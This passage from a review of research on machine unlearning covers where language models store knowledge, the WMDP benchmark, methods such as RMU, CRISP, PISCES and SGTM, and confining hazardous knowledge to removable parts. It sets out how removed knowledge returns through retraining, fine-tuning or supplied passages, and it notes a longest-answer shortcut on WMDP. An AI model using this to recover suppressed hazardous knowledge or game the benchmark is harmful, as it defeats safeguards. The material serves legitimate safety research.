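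The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the location, because the oracle differed from SimNPO in its training objective and in the number of parameters it could change. Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference on a random set of parameters of the same size, so the oracle's advantage could come partly from the objective or from changing less of the model. SimNPO lowered the larger model's score on a general-knowledge test by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5. But MemFlex also lowered it by at most 1.5 points with a precision of 0.500, so avoiding that damage didn't require the right location.

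### Does planted storage resemble natural storage?

The planted parameters in *LACUNA* are scattered at random through nearly the whole model. Ordinary training doesn't impose this placement, and the evidence on recall suggests that it gives different layers different roles. The difference matters for methods that choose whole layers or modules, because no layer is a better choice than another if they all contain the same share of planted parameters. AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is therefore expected from its design, and is weak evidence of how well it would find facts that a model had concentrated in a few layers. Boglioni and colleagues did check precision within the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, and it was no better.

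The restriction also made the data harder to learn. With 1% or 2% of the parameters per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful. With 5%, both memorised enough, though less well than models trained without restrictions. In the larger model, 5% is around 300 million parameters for 200 people. Without the restriction, a model might store the same data in far fewer parameters, or spread it across more.

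In one respect, planted storage is probably easier to erase than natural storage. Each group's data could be stored in only one place, so an oracle that identifies that place locates all of it. Natural facts often seem to have backups, such as the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found, so clearing one location might leave another that could still supply the answer.

On the other hand, Boglioni and colleagues mixed the personal data with billions of tokens of ordinary text, which is closer to a model's original training than a short round of fine-tuning. They accept that ordinary models may not store memories in very specific places. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training, which would reproduce the artificial arrangement in real models.

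### How all three results can hold

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues compared models' behaviour straight after unlearning and found that the true location made no difference. Guo and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues also retrained their models, and the choice of location seemed to matter more in those tests. This would be expected if an update almost anywhere can hide a fact, but erasing it requires changing the parameters that store it.

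The studies also show that existing methods are bad at finding those parameters. The three methods in Lee and colleagues' first experiment did worse than random selection, and none of the ordinary methods in *LACUNA* had a precision much above chance. So knowing the true location could be valuable, but developers currently gain nothing by looking for it with a standard method. The main exception is the lookup layers in Guo and colleagues' work, though these are a much coarser target and finding them took a separate analysis for each kind of fact.

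A fairly simple experiment would test this explanation. Researchers could plant facts in a known region of two models, unlearn them with the same objective in that region of one model and in a random region of equal size in the other, then retrain both models on other facts. Lee and colleagues compared matched regions but did not do this retraining, while Boglioni and colleagues did the retraining but did not compare matched regions. If the planted facts came back equally in both models, it would be doubtful that knowing the location helps even with erasure.

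If the planted parameters are left untouched, the information stays in the model, though other changes could make it very hard to reach. Updating those parameters doesn't guarantee erasure, since training may alter them just enough to change the answer.

### Where knowledge is and where to intervene

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, September 2026) argues that finding knowledge and deciding what to update are separate problems. The researchers planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B through one of two known routes, either the model's own parameters or a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra parameters attached to the model). They then tried to remove 36 facts by each route.

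Their localisation score ranked a true location for a planted fact above a false one 98.1% of the time. But the route used to plant a fact was the better route for removing it in only 17 of the 36 cases. Updating the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they had been planted.

The figure of 17 is close to what chance would give, perhaps because the adapter was the better route for all but one of the facts. If half of the facts went into each place, agreement would then have to be close to half. The experiment shows that one set of parameters can be easier to use than another for nearly every fact, but location could still help in choosing between parameters that are equally easy to use.

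Another result from Qian and colleagues supports the argument more directly. They selected the most promising parameters in a model for each of two unlearning objectives, NPO and SimNPO. The two selections were the same size but shared only about a quarter of their parameters. Changing the objective doesn't change where a fact is stored, so the best place to intervene must depend on something besides storage.

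They therefore rank groups of parameters by the predicted effect of the planned update:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted gain in forgetting if the update changes only that group. R and P are the predicted damage to retained knowledge and to other behaviour that needs protection. N is the predicted effect on neutral text, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a made-up example with N = 1, a group with F = 8 and damage of 6 scores about 2, while one with F = 5 and damage of 1 scores about 4. The second group would rank higher even if the other held more of the fact. Partway through unlearning, the method can replace some of the chosen groups, because the best choice may change as the model does.

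On a version of TOFU, this method beat ten other ways of selecting parameters in 19 of 20 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. Random selection was one of the closest, trailing by 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. With each objective, it beat seven of the nine other alternatives, including a control based on storage. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings.

On the larger *LACUNA* model, the new method did best in all six comparisons that used NPO or SimNPO. With gradient difference, several older methods did better overall, mainly because of their results on birth cities, and the ranking of the leading methods on the other three fields changed when Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds.

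All these comparisons score a model by how much it forgets minus the damage to everything else, without retraining it afterwards to see whether the knowledge returns. They are good evidence that knowing where a fact is stored is a poor guide to changing a model's behaviour efficiently. They don't show a developer which parameters to edit to remove the knowledge for good, because the edits that score best may only hide a fact while doing little other damage.

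## Can hazardous knowledge be located in a trained model?

Most of the unlearning experiments described so far used facts that researchers could list, such as details about invented people. Nobody has a complete list of the knowledge a model contains about a hazardous subject, and nobody chose where existing models would store it. Researchers have to search for it indirectly, usually by comparing how the model processes text on the subject with how it processes other text.

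### What the triplet methods lack

Causal tracing requires a subject to corrupt and a correct answer whose probability can fall and recover. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which uses tracing to choose which layers to update, runs it on 1,000 of the prompts that Meng and colleagues used for ordinary facts. A passage about why an experiment failed has no such subject, and many different continuations could be correct. Researchers could still trace individual facts about viruses, but they would probably find the layers that look up named things in general, which wouldn't separate dangerous virology from textbook virology.

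Editing has a similar problem. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* that removing a concept such as uranium by editing triplets would require listing every relation the model knows about it. They tried MEMIT and AlphaEdit on eleven whole concepts, including Harry Potter and guns. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods cut accuracy on questions about a concept to 16% and 25% of its original level, but accuracy on similar subjects also fell to about 40%. In Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit left accuracy on the concept at 74% of its original level.

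Newer methods can have the same limitation. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) searches for activation patterns that mark a subject, but its prompts are built from triplets about named people and things.

Skills are even harder to locate than facts. Finding a weakness in unfamiliar code relies on a general ability to read code, rather than on recalling an object for a subject, and developers want to keep that ability.

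### How WMDP stands in for hazardous knowledge

Publishing a test made of real weapons instructions would be dangerous, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), an unlearning study that uses the benchmark, reports 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

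The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, but they leave out that material itself. They test expert topics such as advanced virology, which Li and colleagues distinguish from the general science a model should keep. Li and colleagues expect a model that has lost this expert knowledge to be of little use for the dangerous material too.

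While writing the benchmark, its developers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Because both sets came from the same project and used the same format, the result shows only that the public questions can stand in for the private ones, not that either set predicts whether a model could help with an attack.

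Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to turn what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The format also tests recognition more than production, because the model only has to pick one of four letters. The test largely omits planning and troubleshooting, which could matter most to someone with little training. Researchers still rely on WMDP. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with the one that Li and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark.

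### RMU disturbs a chosen layer

That method is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It trains the model to produce meaningless activations on hazardous text and its usual activations on other text. RMU minimises

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

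Here h(t) is the vector at token t after the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's vector there. The direction u is random and fixed during training, c sets how large the new vectors should be, and α sets the weight of the second goal. The forget set contains biology papers and cybersecurity documents, and the retain set contains general Wikipedia text. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers then receive vectors they can't use.

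In Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it dropped sharply on two of those subjects, introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but RMU worked better with the Wikipedia text, which gave it little information about how to separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge in the same fields.

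RMU changes chosen layers of the model, but it doesn't test whether those layers hold the hazardous knowledge, and the random direction it uses has nothing to do with biology. Linear probes on the changed model did only slightly better than guessing at any layer. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge is more than superficially hidden. But probes read activations, which RMU disrupts, while the parameters of all the other layers are unchanged. Li and colleagues also write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and Deeb and Roger's retraining tests support that view.

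### Selecting heads and neurons

MAPE-Unlearn tries to choose the location from data. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, apply it to attention heads and MLP neurons, which they call filters:

1. Give every head and neuron a switch, and measure how the model's error would change if the switch moved slightly. This slope is g.
2. Score each part by g + ½F, where F is the average squared slope, a cheap estimate of how sharply the error curves. The slopes come from the forget and retain sets.
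3. Select the top 10%, then swap some parts within each layer to allow for interactions between them.
4. Run an ordinary unlearning method, but update only the selected parts.

They tested this on Zephyr-7B with several unlearning methods. The table shows accuracy in percent for gradient ascent and for NPO, a gentler method with a similar aim. SURE is a simpler method that selects parts of the model by the size of their gradients on the forget set.

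| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.5 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent, whole model | 26.8 | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| Gradient ascent, SURE selection | 25.7 | 33.0 | 40.3 |
| Gradient ascent, MAPE selection | 27.3 | 31.9 | 41.5 |
| NPO, whole model | 45.4 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| NPO, MAPE selection | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.3 |

Gradient ascent on the whole model almost removes the model's advantage over guessing in biology, but it also removes more than half of its measured general knowledge. Its MMLU score falls from 33.5 points above chance to 15.8. With the MAPE selection, the score falls to 16.5 points above chance. Localisation therefore preserved about 0.6 points of general knowledge and left biology accuracy about 0.5 points higher.

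The biology difference is six questions out of 1,273. A score of 27% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gain there is also within the noise. Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these errors imply. The MAPE selection does slightly better with gradient difference and NPO. Across the three methods and three tests, it beat the whole-model update in eight of nine comparisons, but never by more than about 1.5 points.

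Even a real gain of this size wouldn't show that the selected parts hold the hazardous knowledge. The table has no row for a random 10%, and on another task Lee and colleagues found that random selection did as well as published ways of choosing parameters. The learning rate also differed. With gradient ascent, it was four times as high for the selected parts as for the whole model. SURE gave nearly the same result with a different rule.

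Bao and colleagues also looked for layers that were especially important for unlearning and found that none stood out. In tests on BERT, narrowing the selection further, to individual parameters within the chosen parts, did not improve results.

The training objective mattered far more than which parts of the model were changed. On the same model, RMU reduced biology accuracy to 31.2% and kept MMLU accuracy at 57.1%, without searching for where the knowledge was stored.

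### Features that respond to the subject

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct way to search for a subject, because people can often interpret their features. CRISP, a method from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, uses them to compare text about expert-level virology with general biology. For each feature, it calculates

difference = (tokens in the target text that activate it) − (tokens in the retain text that activate it)

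ratio = (total activation on the target text) / (total activation on the retain text + ε)

The researchers take the features with the largest differences to find those that the virology text activates often. They then discard features whose ratio is below a threshold to remove those that are also strongly active on ordinary biology. Next, they train a LoRA adapter to suppress the remaining features on the target text while keeping the model's activations on the retain text close to the original. A small set of extra sentences helps preserve fluent writing.

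In Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP removed more hazardous biology knowledge than RMU and ELM did, and it did less damage. ELM trains the model to treat hazardous text as it would a harmless alternative. Damage was measured with high-school and college questions on general biology, and with fluency ratings from 0 to 2 given by a separate language model.

| Method | WMDP biology | General biology | MMLU | Fluency |
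|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP lowered scores on neighbouring knowledge by 2.7 points, and RMU lowered them by 9. However, CRISP also reduced the fluency rating by more than a third, and that rating comes from prompts about the subject and topics close to it. The general biology questions also leave out MMLU's virology section, where RMU had done some of its worst damage.

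The advantage was smaller in cybersecurity. CRISP lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 41.0% to 29.4%, compared with 33.7% for RMU, but RMU preserved slightly more computer science and general knowledge. Unlike RMU, CRISP also trains an adapter and protects fluency separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much its choice of features contributed.

One of the features selected in Llama responds to viral infections in mammals, and its strongest associated words are forms of "virus", a concept that a doctor needs as much as an attacker does. In Gemma 2 2B, two selected features had automatic labels about flowers and financial crises, although one was also active on text about viral replication and the other on text about poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the labels may be incomplete or that the features may mix concepts. Either way, the search located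 a topic inside the model, and the separation between dangerous and harmless uses of that topic came mainly from the two sets of text used in training.

Finding a feature in the activations also doesn't show which parameters produce it. Ashuach and colleagues accept that some of the knowledge may survive elsewhere, and leave open whether someone could still extract it.

### Taking parameters apart

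PISCES, the method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed, applies a sparse autoencoder to the parameters themselves. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors, so an autoencoder trained on those outputs can also break down each value vector v:

v ≈ Σ_f m_f w_f

Here w_f is the direction of feature f, and m_f is how much of it the neuron's value vector contains. The method has four steps:

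1. Find features whose directions mostly raise or lower the scores of words connected with the concept, then check the list by hand.
2. Find the neurons whose value vectors contain a large amount of one of these features, compared with the neuron that contains the most.
3. In those vectors, replace the amount of the feature with a value that pushes the model away from the concept.
4. Rebuild the value vectors and put them back into the model.

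Suppose a value vector contains 3 units of a Harry Potter feature and 2 units of a boarding-school feature. The edit changes the 3 to a negative number and leaves the 2 unchanged. Only strongly affected neurons are worth editing, because each rebuilt vector contains a small error and many small errors can damage the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on the same eleven concepts, not on WMDP. In Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES reduced accuracy on a concept to 7.7% of its original level, while preserving 87.6% of the original accuracy on similar subjects and 99.4% on MMLU. RMU was almost as good on all three measures, at 8.3%, 86.7% and 99.3%. The methods differed more after they retrained the models on related text that excluded the test answers. Accuracy on the concepts returned to 93.2% of its original level after RMU and 65.4% after PISCES. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 79.4% and 51.5%.

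This fits the evidence that knowledge is harder to recover when an update changes the parameters that hold it. But retraining restored more than half of the original accuracy, so PISCES missed much of the knowledge or left it partly intact. PISCES edits only MLP layers, and attention heads may hold some of the rest.

PISCES's success also depends on the autoencoder having features that closely match the target concept. In Gemma, it worked best on concepts such as golf and baseball, which had such features, and less well on uranium, which lacked them. Hazardous virology could be at least as difficult, because it shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary virology. A feature for "virus" is easy to find, but no obvious set of words marks knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous.

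### Knowledge, refusal and toxicity

Hazardous knowledge is easy to confuse with harmful behaviour. If a model answers questions about ordinary viruses but refuses one about weapons, a researcher may find activations that distinguish the two cases. Those activations help the model recognise a request or trigger a refusal. Changing them can alter whether the model answers, even if they contain none of the knowledge needed for the answer.

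Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, similarly distinguish dangerous knowledge from toxic language. They cite evidence that the places where a model stores facts stay largely stable when developers train it to be an assistant, but the directions associated with refusal change substantially. They also cite a finding that this training can make a model bypass the parameters that promote toxic language without removing them.

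In their own experiments on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, an RMU-style objective reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. They then trained probes for toxicity at several layers and pushed the activations away from the directions the probes found, which reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions at different layers were mostly quite dissimilar, so no single direction described toxicity throughout the model.

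These results support using different objectives, but they are weaker evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are stored in different places. RMU also performed poorly on dangerous knowledge in these experiments. Its combined score for forgetting and general knowledge was the same as the untouched model's in both Llama and Qwen. Ashuach and colleagues got a large reduction in dangerous knowledge with RMU in the same Llama model after trying 200 settings, so the choice of settings may explain part of the failure.

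*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports WMDP accuracy close to chance and concludes that its method can help locate "compact intervention channels" for safety-relevant behaviour. Such a channel would be useful to a developer, but it could control the model's output without storing any of the hazardous knowledge, so finding one does not show where that knowledge is stored.

### What a score near chance shows

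The clearest evidence on this point comes from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which describes a way to redirect a model's activations while it runs. In Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. The cybersecurity score is slightly below the 28.2% that Li and colleagues reported for RMU on the same model. The method changed no parameters, so all the knowledge must still have been in the model.

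A score near chance therefore shows that the model hardly distinguishes the right letter from the wrong ones on this test. Erased knowledge would produce that result, but so would scrambled activations or a model that always picks the same letter. Any of these may be enough to stop someone who can only send questions to a company's model, but not someone who has downloaded the parameters.

Scores above chance are more informative. RMU's 31.2% on biology, though described as near random, is about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing on 1,273 questions. Some of the excess may come from clues in the wording of the answers. The rest would mean that the unlearned model still uses some of the knowledge, even in the multiple-choice format that developers usually use to judge success.

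*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) argues that these methods share a basic weakness because they change parameters that the model also uses for general abilities. It cites findings that later training on unrelated material restores the knowledge they removed. It proposes moving the knowledge into parts of the model that a developer can remove, instead of searching for it where it already lies.

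## Can training confine hazardous knowledge to a removable part of the model?

A developer training a new model can reserve part of it for hazardous knowledge, arrange training so that the knowledge collects there, and then delete that part. This avoids having to search for the knowledge afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues used masking in a similar way in *LACUNA*, but only to plant personal data for testing other methods.

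### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general technique. Ordinary training adjusts each parameter using the gradient of the model's error, so every example can change the whole model. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on what the example is about.

Cloud and colleagues tried it on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories. The subject to remove was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The procedure had three steps:

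1. Expand: add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected tokens in the forest stories, slow or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story had a label, leaving those stories out of training gave the most lasting removal. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But routing made the model worse at the other stories.

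In a larger test, the researchers trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the error on ordinary web text even more than on virology papers. Virology papers showed the larger increase only after 32 steps of retraining on ordinary text. After further retraining on two virology documents, the error on virology papers was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The virology figure was almost the same with the 20 words excluded, so the neurons had stored information about more than those words. However, retraining on two documents is a very mild test of whether the model can recover the knowledge.

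### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They then divided the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Parts the model uses to predict | Parts the text can change |
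|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Only the reserved part |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Everything else | All | All |

For text on the subject to remove, the change to a parameter θ is

change = −η × m × ∂L/∂θ

where η is the step size, L is the error, and m is 1 for reserved parameters and 0 for all others. The second group of text trains the rest of the model to manage without the reserved part. At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

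Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations instead. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets some unreserved parameters learn from the labelled text.

### Why unlabelled text settles in the same place

No classifier will find every document about a hazardous subject, but Cloud and colleagues observed that unlabelled text on that subject still tends to train the reserved part of the model. They call this effect absorption. They suggest that labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part, and that these features then help the model predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from.

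A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose the reserved part contributes r to the right answer, the rest of the model contributes s, and training minimises

½(1 − r − s)²

The gradient is the same for r and s, so each unlabelled example raises both equally. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5, and deleting the reserved part leaves half the knowledge behind. If labelled examples have already raised r to 0.9, only 0.1 remains to be learned, and s ends at 0.05. If a developer instead filters the data but misses these examples, there is no reserved part and s rises to 1.

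Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They trained one model with correct labels, then measured its gradients with the masks off. Relative to the size of the parameters, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved part than elsewhere, but the rest of the model received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

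They also measured how much Spanish reached the rest of the model:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage is the leakage, and it stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition.

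Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging. But leakage is measured as a share, and the largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the absolute amount that leaked may not have fallen. Spanish is also easier to tell apart from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary virology.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

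Shilov and colleagues next trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier and were imperfect, since an article about a disease may contain biology without being labeled as biology.

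The table shows how much of an ordinary training run would give the same performance on each kind of article.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because filtering left more training time for other articles. SGTM removed the most biology and kept far more of the related subjects than the strict filter, but much less than the weak filter. A developer would have to decide whether removing the last few percent of biology is worth that loss. When Shilov and colleagues compared the models at equal performance on other subjects throughout training, SGTM did better, with a higher error on biology than either filter.

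The SGTM model was much harder to retrain on biology than a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning with RMU. The RMU model regained its original performance on biology with 13 million tokens of biology text, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the strictly filtered and SGTM models needed 92 million. The whole dataset contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model had to relearn much of the subject from scratch. Part of its resistance came from being slightly worse in general. When compared with filtered models that were trained less so that their general performance matched, the SGTM model was about as resistant as the weakly filtered one, though the SGTM model recovered faster at first.

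One SGTM training run could also produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With the settings above, however, the full model was poor at biology even before deletion, with performance equivalent to 15% of an ordinary training run. Looser masking raised this to 70%, and deletion still lowered it to 12%.

### Leaving the text out

The obvious alternative is to filter hazardous text out of the training data, which has been tested on a larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from the WMDP biology papers, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Another version used a classifier to keep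 some of the flagged documents in the final training stage. Filtering for this version took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much training for a determined attacker. They think obtaining good enough text may be the greater obstacle.

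They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. So they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the added test.

The main drawback of filtering is that it removes useful text along with the dangerous text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flags belong to that subject. A more selective filter would remove less ordinary biology but miss more of the dangerous material. Absorption eases this tradeoff because a developer can label only the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones unlabelled.

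### Several removable subjects

Filtering also requires a separate training run for every combination of subjects that a developer wants to offer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects. They added small MLP modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for private code. The developer can switch off the modules for any subject.

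In a model with 800 million parameters and fully labeled data, GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models with about a fifth of the training compute. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtered models performed like one 85% of the way through. The 60% partly reflects general language ability, because much of the error on virology text depends on ordinary English, which every model learns.

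The separation became clearer as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and above. Training a model on filtered text and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject is simpler, and it did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several subjects were switched on together. They don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

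### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

These methods all require training a model from scratch. REX, proposed in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* in October 2026, works on existing mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most often compared with general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
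2. Continue training. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router, while general text can change only the original experts and the router. Extra terms in the training objective push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Cut out the new experts and use a light round of RMU to disrupt what remains.
4. For later training, put the new experts back so that they absorb any related material, then cut them out again before release.

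The researchers compared REX with nine unlearning methods on three models, including Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters. They then gave every model the same 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Original | REX, before and after fine-tuning | RMU, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 |
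| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 |

Among the methods that did not ruin the model's general abilities, REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning on all three models, in both biology and cybersecurity. Its lead over the next best method was at least 19.5 points in biology but as little as 1.5 in cybersecurity. Choosing the longest answer might explain some of the accuracy that remains after REX, but not scores near 80%.

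Cutting out the removable experts accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. In Qwen3.5, cutting them out without the RMU step left biology accuracy at 62.9%, so the rest of the model retained roughly two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. The drop did depend on which experts were cut, however. In Intern-S2, cutting the removable experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while cutting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

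The fine-tuning results also depend on the developer doing the fine-tuning, with the new experts temporarily put back. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. When the researchers fine-tuned the reduced Qwen3.5 directly, its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, which was still lower than the 78.8% that followed the same RMU step without relocation. But the fine-tuning data was general instruction text that left out the life sciences, so deliberate retraining on biology would presumably restore more.

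### What separation saves

REX has limited success partly because the two kinds of knowledge are already mixed together. Researchers have long suspected that this entanglement makes unlearning damage other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this by using SGTM to control how entangled a model's knowledge was.

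They trained six versions of the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. One had ordinary training throughout, and the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. With more SGTM, the models' final-layer vectors for biology articles were further from those for other subjects, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The researchers left the reserved part in place and then applied three ordinary unlearning methods, none of which used information about where the biology knowledge was.

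For the same increase in error on biology, RMU and a form of gradient ascent did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. With the third method, which pushes parameters away from their original values, the damage to the ordinary model was only about 1.3 times the damage to the most separated models, and the margins of error overlapped. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold reduction was small in absolute terms.

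The data and unlearning methods were the same, so the differences must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement may not be the only cause. SGTM also concentrates biology in a few heads and neurons, so the benefit could come from where the knowledge is stored as well as from how separate its representations are. In either case, separating subjects during training can make later unlearning easier, even if nobody deletes the reserved part.

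### Knowledge from the prompt and from neighbouring science

Deleting knowledge from the parameters doesn't stop a model from using what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each biology question, the models answered well. A method that disrupts activations on harmful text largely prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, because it could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and give trusted users access to a database of it.

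Overlap with useful science is harder to deal with. After REX removed biology from Intern-S2, accuracy on general-knowledge questions in ten biology and health subjects was 68.2%, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. Accuracy on all other subjects differed by one point. REX therefore removed much ordinary biology and medicine along with the hazardous knowledge.

A smaller reserved part or narrower labels might spare more of the model's useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could in principle remove a narrower set of abilities than a filter broad enough to be safe. But they note that a model may learn enough from general biology to work out what the dangerous papers contain. Absorption would not solve this, because the developer wants to keep the general biology and so must leave it outside the part they delete.
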